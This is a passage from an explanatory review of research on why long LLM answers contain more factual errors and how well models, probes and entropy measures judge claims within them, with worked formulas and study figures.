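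They also made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Factual precision | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false openings made the text that followed hardly any less accurate. In one case the researchers changed the radio host Mike Trivisonno's city from Cleveland to Cincinnati, but the model's next sentence still placed his show in Cleveland. The model also left out a birth date that it had got wrong in the original version. But the experiment tested only one early mistake, often a minor one, that the researchers had supplied. A model's own mistake may be more consistent with the other things it is likely to write.

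Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives propagation a larger role. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio rose with model size. The effect remained when he used only responses containing both true and false claims. Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.1 implies a ratio of around two, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Several claims may also be false in a difficult stretch of a response, such as a list of minor awards, without one causing another.

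Chakrabarti then intervened during the writing. A stronger model ran alongside the first one and, where the two diverged sharply, the procedure made the first model less likely to choose words on which their disagreement was unusually far from its average. This removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the response, so the choice of words during writing clearly matters. But the stronger model's knowledge also influences that choice, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from interrupting a chain of errors. Another limitation is that Claude labeled the claims using web search, and no human checked the labels.

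Error propagation lowers accuracy more when later steps depend on earlier ones. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background statements to 460 science and programming questions and tested 18 models. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with the false statements. An early error may therefore lower accuracy more in a long answer that builds an argument than in a biography.

### The length of the preceding text

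Models may become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking for two-part biographies. The first part covered either early or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. The second part was always 200 words about the person's career, and they scored only that part.

A few hundred words of preceding text seem to have little effect on GPT-4o's precision. It fell from 92.50% to 92.26% with a longer preceding section on early life, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% with a longer one on personal life.

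Models do make up more answers, however, when the context is much longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about things that weren't in the documents they were given. With 32,000 tokens of text, seven of 35 models made up answers less than 10% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, none stayed below 10%. But the models were given this text to read, whereas a model writing a long biography produces the text itself.

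Errors can also accumulate when the input contains all the facts the model needs. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries of long documents became less faithful towards the end, particularly in summaries of about 800 words. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found a similar pattern in image descriptions and suggested that the underlying cause is context rather than length itself. A model summarizing a document can't run out of remembered facts, as it might when writing a biography, so late errors in these tasks must have at least one other cause.

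### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion. In a short answer, a model can stick to the facts it recalls most reliably. As the answer gets longer, the model has to add less reliable details.

One experiment tested this by comparing answers of the same total length. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, separately, 400 words about their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers that each spent 200 words on early life and 200 on career, with the order reversed in the second answer. Both conditions had the same topics and the same number of words on each, but the first required the model to go deeper into one topic at a time.

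Answers were less accurate when they covered one topic in depth than when they spread the words over two. Precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Across all three pairs of topics, spreading the words over two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points.

This is good evidence that how much a model has to say about one topic matters, regardless of the answer's total length. It is weaker evidence about what the model knows. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe its knowledge directly and that they mainly tested one model. There may also be little public information about an obscure person's childhood, in which case any writer would be likely to pad 400 words on it, and the evaluator would have little to check them against.

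One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits the explanation badly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly states that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. They present this as the kind of detail that longer answers add. But the 100-word version also covered his time in that office, and dated its start to February 2010. The model had given a different date for the same event, rather than adding a new fact because it had run out of others.

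Whether a model can recognize its own errors depends partly on why it made them. If it invented a detail because it had no better information, it will probably have little information to check that detail against. If it had the right information but failed to use it while writing, it may answer correctly when asked about the detail separately.

If exhaustion causes the errors, writing less should reduce them, and a training reward for factual precision can push a model to write less. But shorter answers aren't always more accurate. *Phare* (2025) found that instructing models to be concise made them worse at resisting misinformation, perhaps because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it.

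### The same question, alone and with four others

Researchers can test whether a model loses facts in a long answer that it can otherwise supply only if they ask for the same facts in both short and long form. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed and half among the least. For each topic, they wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for all five facts. The questions on the Punic Wars, for example, asked when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, who fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against reference answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92%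 of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones.

All the models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time, except two models with 1 billion parameters, which did badly either way. Most models were either right in both formats or wrong in both for 73% to 78% of the facts, so they got roughly a quarter right in one format and wrong in the other. This agreement looks better than it is because it includes the facts a model got wrong both times, and every model had more of those than facts it got right both times.

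In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The next answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. These runs could reflect propagation or differences between topics, because a model that knows a popular topic well will produce runs of right answers and an obscure topic will produce runs of wrong ones, even if no answer affects the next. The correlation used by Zhao and colleagues largely removes the differences between topics by comparing each claim with the average for its own biography.

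The scoring also counts an omitted fact as wrong, so some of the decline may come from models leaving out the last items on the list rather than making false claims about them. Each long question listed its five items in a fixed order, and the later ones may have been harder.

Even so, exhaustion can't easily explain why models did better on the short questions, because the models couldn't choose which facts to give. To look for a cause, the researchers switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to see which ones an answer depended on. The components that mattered in the short and long formats overlapped somewhat more for facts a model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one (0.316 against 0.272, on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that a model sometimes retrieves a fact differently when it has to produce several at once.

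Exhaustion is the best-supported explanation for the fall in accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies, but it probably isn't the only reason that longer answers contain more errors. The mismatch between formats is more encouraging for self-judgment than exhaustion is, because a model might still reject a false claim when asked about it alone.

### What more errors do to an unchanged judge

Suppose now that answers get longer and less accurate while the judge in the earlier example still accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 50% of false ones. If p is the share of claims that are true, its accuracy is

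0.9 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4 × p

Each ten-point drop in factual precision therefore lowers the judge's accuracy by four points. The middle row of the table uses the precision of GPT-4o's 500-word biographies.

| Share of claims that are true | Judge's accuracy | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| 90.5% | 86.2% | 94.5% | 34.4% |
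| 70% | 78% | 80.8% | 68.2% |

Accuracy drops by ten points between the top and bottom rows, and almost one in five accepted claims is false in the bottom row, so a reader who relies on accepted claims is much worse off. But rejected claims are also far more likely to be false. The judge did worse than accepting everything when 95% of claims were true, but in the bottom row it does eight points better than accepting everything.

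For studies that report only accuracy, the formula gives a rough test of whether the judge's ability changed. Zhao and colleagues measured a fall in precision from 94.5% to 90.5% in biographies, which would lower this judge's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The fall from 51.3% to 30.1% in the five-part answers would lower it by 8.5 points. If a judge with these rates lost much more accuracy than this in either case, its ability must have changed too.

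The judge also underestimates how much worse the text has become. *Balanced Accuracy* shows that the difference a judge measures in the share of true claims equals the real difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.4 here. The judge accepts 88 of 100 claims when 95 are true and 78 when 70 are true, so a developer who tracked factual precision by having a model grade its own answers would measure a 25-point fall as a 10-point fall.

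Length can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that simple length statistics often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods. A method that rates long answers as less likely to be correct could therefore score well on a mix of short and long answers without being able to tell which claim in a long answer is false.

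A judge's ability may still change as answers grow. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, or how much repeated answers differ in meaning, for false claims. It was 28% to 34% lower for a false claim that directly followed another than for the first in a run, so a detector that relies on disagreement between repeated answers would be more likely to miss the later ones.

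## Judging the claims inside a long answer

A claim from the middle of a biography, such as the year a journalist moved to another newspaper, is usually harder to judge than a trivia answer. Two studies measured how well models judge such claims in their own answers. Tu and colleagues showed the model one claim at a time, without the biography it came from. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) left the whole answer in the conversation and asked the model about single sentences.

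Tu and colleagues' judge doesn't see the biography, so the biography's length can't affect its judgments. Any difference between early and late claims has to come from the claims themselves. Obeso and colleagues' judge has to locate claims in a long text as well as judge them.

### ChatGPT and its own biographies

In a paper that first appeared in 2024 and came out in a workshop's proceedings in November 2025, Tu and colleagues used the 183 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled by hand. The biographies had a factual precision of 58%. Tu and colleagues sorted the sentences by relative position (the third sentence of six is at 50%) into five groups, from the beginning of the text to the end. Later groups contained a larger share of unsupported claims. The researchers then asked ChatGPT about the claims and calculated, for each group, the share of true claims it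 accepted (Self-Known) and the share of errors it detected (Self-Unknown).

The rates depended on how the question was asked. With the "None of the above" option described earlier, ChatGPT stopped accepting many of the true claims it had accepted without it, but still accepted nearly all of the false ones. It was most likely to stop accepting a true claim towards the end of a biography.

Tu and colleagues prefer the version with the extra option. They argue that it shows whether the model knows the answer, and interpret the changed verdicts as a sign of doubt. They may be right about ChatGPT's confidence, but this version is worse at telling true claims from false ones. The acceptance rate on true claims falls while the error detection rate hardly changes, so Youden's J, the sum of the two rates minus one, falls too. Using this version to remove errors from a biography would delete many more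 true claims and catch almost no additional false ones.

A verdict can also change because the question is unclear, even when the model knows the fact. GPT-4 Turbo turned each claim into a question, and that step can remove context needed to understand the claim. If a biography states that a judge took office in 2009, and the question leaves out which office, "None of the above" is a sensible reply.

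### Six larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models, always using the version with "None of the above". They took 100 biographies from each model, with 41 to 68 claims per biography on average. Even the strongest models generally accepted only about half of their own true claims, so they would have to reject more than half of their false claims to do better than chance.

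The number of unsupported claims rose towards the end of the biographies, but the two rates barely changed with position in some of the stronger models. Late claims may therefore be false more often without being harder to judge. If so, the judge is like the unchanged judge in the previous section, and its rejections are more likely to be right near the end of a biography than at the beginning.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from ChatGPT's biographies because the labels came from an automatic version of FActScore. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, those automatic labels matched human annotators' labels on only 70% of claims. Labels that noisy can hide a real change between the beginning and the end of an answer.

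Comparisons between the models are also unreliable. Claude 3 Opus declined to write about 42% of the people and Gemini about 30%, but Mixtral, one of the Mistral models, almost never declined. Claude and Gemini therefore wrote mainly about people they had more information on, which probably made their claims easier to judge.

### Calculating factual precision from the verdicts

Tu and colleagues also propose a formula for factual precision. Let σ be the share of claims that are true, SK the Self-Known rate and SU the Self-Unknown rate. The judge accepts a share SK of the true claims and a share 1 − SU of the false ones, so overall it accepts

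SK × σ + (1 − SU) × (1 − σ)

Their derivation assumes that the model isn't overconfident and that it was about equally likely to write the true and the false parts of its answer. In practice, this means that the share of claims judged correct equals the share that is true:

σ = SK × σ + (1 − SU) × (1 − σ)

Collecting the terms with σ gives

σ × (2 − SU − SK) = 1 − SU

and therefore

σ = (1 − SU) / (2 − SU − SK)

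The starting assumption holds only if the judge wrongly rejects exactly as many claims as it wrongly accepts, and there's no general reason why it should.

For a judge with an SK of 0.9 and an SU of 0.5, the formula gives a factual precision of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. For a better judge with the same SK that catches 90% of errors instead of 50%, the estimate drops to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, even though the text is the same. For a perfect judge, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

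It also gives the same answer for very different texts if the judge's rates stay fixed. A better estimate uses the share of claims that the judge accepted, which we can call a. Solving the expression for that share, without assuming that a equals σ, gives

σ = (a − (1 − SU)) / (SK + SU − 1)

The table applies both formulas to the judge with an SK of 0.9 and an SU of 0.5.

| True claims out of 100 | Claims accepted | Tu and colleagues' formula | Formula using the accepted share |
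|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88 | 83% | 95% |
| 80 | 82 | 83% | 80% |
| 50 | 70 | 83% | 50% |

Measuring SK and SU requires labels for which claims are true, and anyone who has those labels can get factual precision by counting. A formula is therefore useful only when the rates are measured on one set of texts and used to estimate factual precision in another. The version with the accepted share can do this if the rates are similar in both sets and the judge is clearly better than chance. The judge's accuracy matters because the formula divides by J. When J is 0.4, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes an error of 2.5 points in the estimate.

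On ChatGPT's biographies, Tu and colleagues' estimates nevertheless came close to the human labels in all five groups of sentences. This shows that ChatGPT's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out, but not that ChatGPT could tell which claims were false. A judge that accepted 58% of the claims at random would have an SK of 0.58 and an SU of 0.42, and the formula would return 58%.

### What a high Self-Unknown score means

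Tu and colleagues found that factual precision tended to be higher where SK was higher and lower where SU was higher. SU is the share of false claims that the judge catches, so it should be as high as possible, but Tu and colleagues treat scores well above zero as a sign of limited self-knowledge.

A more likely explanation for the pattern is that the model rejects more claims of every kind when the material is unfamiliar. Suppose it accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 40% of false ones at the beginning of a biography, then accepts 70% and rejects 60% at the end. J is 0.3 in both places, so its ability to separate true claims from false ones hasn't changed. It just rejects more of both at the end, where the text is least accurate.

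SK and SU therefore reflect both a model's ability to judge claims and its general lean towards one verdict. For this reason, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests models on the same claims in eight languages, uses a ranking measure instead of accuracy. In some languages, several of the models leaned so strongly towards one verdict that their accuracy dropped, whether or not they could tell true claims from false ones.

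Another experiment by Tu and colleagues contradicts the link they draw between SU and factual precision. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 relevant Wikipedia passages to write from, which made the biographies more accurate. But Gemini's SK fell and its SU rose, and under their formula both changes imply lower accuracy.

The researchers argue convincingly that SK is lower because the judge lacked the passages available to the model that wrote the answer. Gemini could correctly write that the Los Angeles journalist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was born on March 18, 1923, because it had her Wikipedia article. A judge working from memory may not know whether that is true.

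By contrast, the grader in Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' comparison of short and long responses had reference answers, and it was about as accurate on the long responses as on the short ones. The long responses covered only five facts each, but the result suggests that having nothing to check an answer against is a bigger problem for a judge than having to read a longer answer.

### Asking Llama about its own sentences

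Obeso and colleagues compared short and long answers from two open Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The short answers were responses to TriviaQA questions. For the long ones, the researchers asked about topics such as medicine, court cases and famous people, and requested as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. A model could write up to 2,048 tokens, well over a thousand words.

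After each answer, the researchers quoted one of its sentences and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. This worked best of the many ways of asking they tried. Asking about a whole sentence worked much better than asking about a single name or date, perhaps because a fragment such as "1948" is not a claim on its own.

The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. The 70B model did substantially better than the 8B one.

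If each verdict is a plain yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of true items the judge accepts and the share of errors it catches. At these AUROCs, a judge that accepts 90% of true items would catch 72% to 88% of the errors in the short answers, but only 26% to 46% in the long ones.

Poor prompting could explain these results, so the researchers also trained the models on this exact task, using 10,000 examples from long answers with the correct yes or no for each sentence. The models improved only marginally. The researchers acknowledge that other training data, such as examples with written-out reasoning, might have worked better.

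### How a probe works

The same models contained much better information about which details were false. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this list as its input:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then sums the results and b. The sigmoid function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false detail. Obeso and colleagues took h from a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

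Training fits w and b to the labels without changing the language model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also leaves the language model unchanged, but uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum.

To get labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out names, dates, citations and similar details in the long answers and check each with a web search. They counted a detail as false if Claude found it to be wrong or couldn't find enough information about it.

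A detail usually spans several tokens, and the mistake may be in only one of them, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The probe's score for a detail is therefore the highest score of any of its tokens.

A stronger version, the LoRA probe, trains small additions to the language model's own weights along with the probe. This can damage the model, and without a limit on the changes, the 8B model's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output brought accuracy back to 71.2% and barely reduced the probe's performance.

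The table compares the AUROC of these methods. Each range covers both Llama models. The long-answer figures are for sentences in the first row and for single details in the others.

| Method | Trivia answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.81–0.89 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Token entropy | 0.84–0.94 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81–0.91 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.92–0.95 | 0.85–0.87 |
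| LoRA probe | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89–0.90 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It needs no labelled training data, yet on long answers it beat asking the model to judge its own claims. The probes also worked on medical questions from a benchmark that wasn't in their training data, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87.

At a false alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probes caught 68% to 72% of the false details in the long answers. The example judge in the first section catches 50% at the same false alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues still consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

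In an experiment with hard short questions, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell from about 21 to 10.

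Probes trained on single details can also miss false claims about how those details are connected. For example, a sentence could falsely say that a real senator opposed a real treaty, even though every name and date in it is correct. The labelling sometimes caught such errors by marking a longer phrase, but the method isn't designed to find them.

### What the gap between probes and answers suggests

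The obvious interpretation is that the model has information about which details are false but doesn't use it when asked to judge them. The weak effect of fine-tuning supports this, since models fine-tuned on similar labels still did badly.

Timing may be part of the reason. A probe uses the hidden state at the token where the model writes a doubtful date. A model answering a follow-up question has to retrieve information about its uncertainty from hundreds of tokens earlier, and nothing in its ordinary training may have taught it to do so. These experiments did not test this explanation directly.

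The probe works almost as well on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through a second model and used the second model's probe. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a model's own text. Most of the signal must therefore come from the text and the reading model's knowledge of the subject, rather than from having written the text, so the probe's success doesn't mean that a model recognizes its own mistakes as it makes them.

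A probe can also detect a signal that has little effect on the model's behaviour. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports a probe that detected hallucinations with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers removed the direction the probe relied on from the hidden states, the model kept hallucinating, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that adjusting activations along the detected signal did not correct the errors. So a model may not be able to learn to report information that a probe can extract.

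Probes may also score highly because they learn quirks of the test. *PARALLAX* (2026) tries to separate real detection from artifacts of how researchers build benchmarks. In Obeso and colleagues' data, for example, Claude may have marked true but obscure details as unsupported because it couldn't find evidence for them. A probe could then score well partly by detecting obscurity.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the probes' ability on short answers carries over to long ones. They trained some probes only on trivia answers and others only on long answers. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than the others, however much trivia they trained on. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05. Detecting errors in long text apparently requires something that probes don't learn from trivia.

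### How much of the drop is real?

The drop from 0.81–0.89 to 0.58–0.68 looks dramatic, but the two tests differ in more than length.

The trivia questions were unusually easy to judge. The researchers drew five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removed the questions it got right only some of the time, which would be the hardest to judge. Kumaran's broader tests of short answers gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77 for verbalized confidence, so an ordinary set of short questions would probably have produced a smaller drop.

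The selection of sentences also made the long test easier. The researchers kept only sentences whose labelled details were all supported or all unsupported. Many sentences in real biographies mix supported and unsupported details, as 40% of ChatGPT's did in the FActScore study. A single wrong date among correct names is easier to miss than a sentence that is wrong throughout, so the models might have done even worse than 0.58 to 0.68 on ordinary sentences.

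Judging whole sentences may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared methods that check whether repeated answers agree, and generally got better results by scoring claims than sentences. They didn't ask models to judge their own text, but a model doing so would also have a clearer question to answer if it were given a single claim, such as "she was born in Los Angeles", rather than a sentence containing several.

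Label errors have the opposite effect, making the models look worse on long answers than they are. Trivia answers were checked against reference answers, while the labels for long answers came from Claude's searches. To test that process, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The process found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. A human annotator who checked 50 details from real answers agreed with 84% of the labels.

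To estimate how much this matters, suppose that 30% of the details in the long answers are false and that labelling mistakes occur at the rates measured in the test. About 31% of the details labelled false would then be true. Even a perfect yes-or-no judge would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84, assuming that the false details missed in labelling were left unlabelled, as they were in the test. If a judge treats the mislabelled details like any other true ones, a measured AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68 corresponds to a real one of about 0.62 to 0.76.

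That still leaves a gap between short and long answers, but if 20% of the details were false instead of 30%, the upper figure would be 0.82, which is within the range for trivia. These calculations are rough because the models judged sentences, while the audit checked details. They may also overcorrect, since LoRA probes reached 0.89 to 0.90 on the same kind of labels, above the supposed ceiling. Either the labels are more accurate on real answers or the probes learned Claude's labelling habits.

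The other methods scored lower on long answers than on trivia. Scores fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for linear and LoRA probes, by 0.13 for token entropy with the 70B model and 0.20 with the 8B model, and by a little over 0.2 for asking the model. Some of the drop is common to every method and probably reflects the choice of questions, the noisier labels or the difficulty of the details. The rest seems specific to methods that don't learn from labelled long answers or, like the fine-tuned models, learn little from them.

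The second assumption of self-grading, that a model able to judge short answers can also judge claims in long ones, therefore holds only in part. Both Llama models still judged long answers better than chance, but not well enough for their judgments alone to determine which sentences to delete. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that a claim's position in the answer matters less than whether the model has the knowledge to judge it. A developer who can access a model's activations should prefer a probe to asking the model directly, at least for names, dates and other specific details.

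### Newer models

No research paper seems to have repeated either experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The models that judged their own text in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. The 70B Llama did better than the 8B one, which suggests that today's much stronger models would do better. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 82% of true statements, while Tu and colleagues' models accepted about half. But the statements in Davidson and colleagues' test came from the researchers, not from the models' own long answers, and the question had no "None of the above" option. The small audit of DeepSeek Flash's biographical claims was encouraging, but it included too few errors to settle whether today's models do better.

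Probe results may not carry over unchanged to newer models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether a model will succeed from its activations before it starts to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. The activations still contained the information, but the linear probe could no longer extract as much of it.

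## Judging a long answer as a whole

If 27 of the 30 claims in a biography are true, calling the whole biography correct ignores three errors. Calling it incorrect is right if a single false claim makes an answer incorrect, but it is a poor description of a text that is 90% accurate.

A percentage can also be ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that a model that is "90% confident" in a long answer may be 90% sure that the answer contains no errors, or certain that 90% of it is correct. If each of 30 claims has an independent 90% chance of being true, we should expect 27 to be true, but the chance that all 30 are true is only 0.9^30, or about 4%. Huang and colleagues therefore express confidence as a distribution, with a separate probability for each level of correctness.

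### Three questions about one answer

A whole-response verdict is a single judgment or score for an entire answer. Someone who wants to publish a biography without checking it needs to know whether every claim is true. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs the share of claims that are true. Someone choosing between two drafts only needs to know which is more accurate.

Even the choice between drafts requires a definition. Suppose one draft has 30 claims, 27 of them true, and another has only 10 claims, all true. The short draft has higher factual precision, but the long one tells the reader more. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formula for Wei and colleagues' combined score, in which recall depends on K, the number of supported claims a reader would want:

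F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The short draft scores higher if a reader wants 10 supported claims (1.00 versus 0.95), but the long draft scores higher if the reader wants 30 (0.90 versus 0.50).

Which judge performs best can also depend on how the verdict is defined. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a reference answer and asked whether another answer was supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one dataset, the "partially supported" answers contained half of the reference's content, so they could be incomplete without containing a false claim. When GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and checked them against the reference, it labelled only 16% of these answers correctly. When it split the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part, it labelled 87% correctly.

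In the second case, GPT-4.1 was looking for omissions, so this doesn't make it a better judge of truth there. Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. With these labels, checking the answer's claims worked better than judging the answer as a whole, but the reverse was true with the original labels.

### Is every claim true?

The example judge from the first section wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and correctly rejects 50% of false ones. Suppose it flags an answer whenever it rejects at least one claim. If all n claims are true, the answer goes unflagged with probability 0.9^n, because the judge must accept every claim. If exactly one claim is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9^(n−1), because the judge must accept the false claim as well as the n − 1 true ones.

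| Claims in the answer | Flagged if all are true | Flagged if exactly one is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 10 | 65% | 81% | 15 points |
| 30 | 96% | 98% | 2 points |

The judge is just as good at judging single claims in the last row as in the first. But with 30 claims it flags nearly everything, so a flag reveals almost nothing. The difference between the two flag rates is

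0.9^n − 0.5 × 0.9^(n−1) = 0.4 × 0.9^(n−1)

The 0.4 is the judge's Youden's J. Each additional true claim multiplies the difference by 0.9, because it gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

A less sensitive rule helps somewhat. If the judge flags a 30-claim answer only when it doubts at least four claims, it flags 35% of fully true answers and 45% of those with one error. That nine-point gap is about the largest any such threshold can produce, and it is still less than a quarter of the gap for a single claim.

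Reducing false alarms helps more, but to flag no more than 10% of fully true 30-claim answers under the original rule, the judge could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 285. None of the judges in the earlier sections came close to that rate.

High accuracy is as misleading for whole answers as it is for single claims. GPT-4o's 500-word biographies have a factual precision of 90.5%. At that rate, only about 5% of 30-claim answers would be entirely true if errors were independent, so a judge that flagged every answer as containing an error, without reading it, would be right about 95% of the time. Errors in real answers cluster to some extent, so this judge's accuracy would probably be somewhat lower.

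The calculations also assume that the judge's verdicts are independent, meaning that doubting one claim doesn't change the chance that it doubts another. This is probably not quite true, because a judge may doubt most claims in an obscure person's biography and accept nearly all of them in a famous person's.

Suppose the judge's false alarm rate is 2% for half of the answers and 18% for the other half, so the average is still 10%. Suppose also that the judge catches 50% of errors in both halves. It then flags 73% of fully true 30-claim answers and 86% of those with one error. The difference is 13 points instead of two because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer answers.

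In the extreme case, the judge flags every true claim in 10% of answers and none in the rest, so it flags only 10% of fully true answers, however long they are. Correlated verdicts can therefore make this kind of judgment much more useful than the table suggests. But if a judge flags every claim about obscure people, and their biographies contain more errors, the correlation can also make it look better at finding errors than it is.

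### The share that is true and the better of two answers

Estimates of factual precision, by contrast, become more reliable as answers get longer. When 27 of 30 claims are true, the example judge accepts 25.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The formula in the previous section converts the number of accepted claims into an estimate of the number that are true, but it also magnifies this random variation. The estimate of factual precision then has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless for a single answer of this length. With 100 claims and the same factual precision, the standard deviation falls to about eight points. If the estimates are averaged over 100 answers of 30 claims each, it falls to 1.5 points, provided that the judge's two rates are known and stay the same.

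Longer answers are also easier to compare if the difference in accuracy is large enough. Suppose that 29 of 30 claims are true in one answer and 24 of 30 in another. If the judge chooses the answer in which it marks fewer claims as doubtful, and chooses at random when they tie, it picks the more accurate one about 78% of the time. If both answers have twice as many claims and the same error rates, it succeeds about 87% of the time.

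The third assumption of self-grading, that claim judgments combine into a useful verdict, therefore holds for only some verdicts. A moderately good judge of claims can compare long answers or track the average accuracy of many of them, but it can't certify that a long answer is free of errors. A model that gives the whole answer one score, instead of combining separate claim judgments, may do worse because it may not consider every claim or weigh them equally.

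Most direct tests of models scoring their own long answers are old, with discouraging results. Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, score each of their own answers several times, then compared the average score with the answer's measured correctness, which GPT-4 rated for most of the tasks. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.27 across four tasks. For tasks with mostly factual answers, agreement among several answers to the same question predicted correctness much better, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.39. For explanations and news summaries, the two methods were about equally weak. These figures concern more than factual accuracy, since GPT-4's ratings could also reflect qualities such as relevance and coherence.

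A model can also score well on whole answers while judging individual claims poorly. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that models that appeared well calibrated on whole responses did poorly on single claims. This can happen when overconfidence in some claims cancels out underconfidence in others. Suppose a model gives half of its claims 95% confidence and the other half 75%, but 80% of the first half and 90% of the second are true. Its average confidence is 85%, and 85% of its claims are true, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the answer as a whole. But its confidence is 15 points too high for the first half and 15 points too low for the second, and it is more confident in the claims that are less likely to be true.

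The scoring scale also affects how well a judge can pick out a correct answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), judges scored 16 responses to each of 300 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other areas. On a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 responses tied for the top score on average. The response that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest was correct 67% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 47.5% for a random choice. On a scale from 1 to 100, there were far fewer ties and Opus's top choice was correct 91% of the time, so the lower figure was largely a result of the coarser scale.

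Current models do well at choosing among fairly short responses. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four responses, GPT-5.6 chose correctly 93% of the time without reasoning and Opus 5.5 did so 94% of the time with it, compared with 25% for guessing. But responses in RewardBench 2 average only 312 tokens, and other models wrote them. Choosing between two long answers that each contain several errors may be harder, especially if the judge made those errors itself.

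### Judges report fewer errors in longer text

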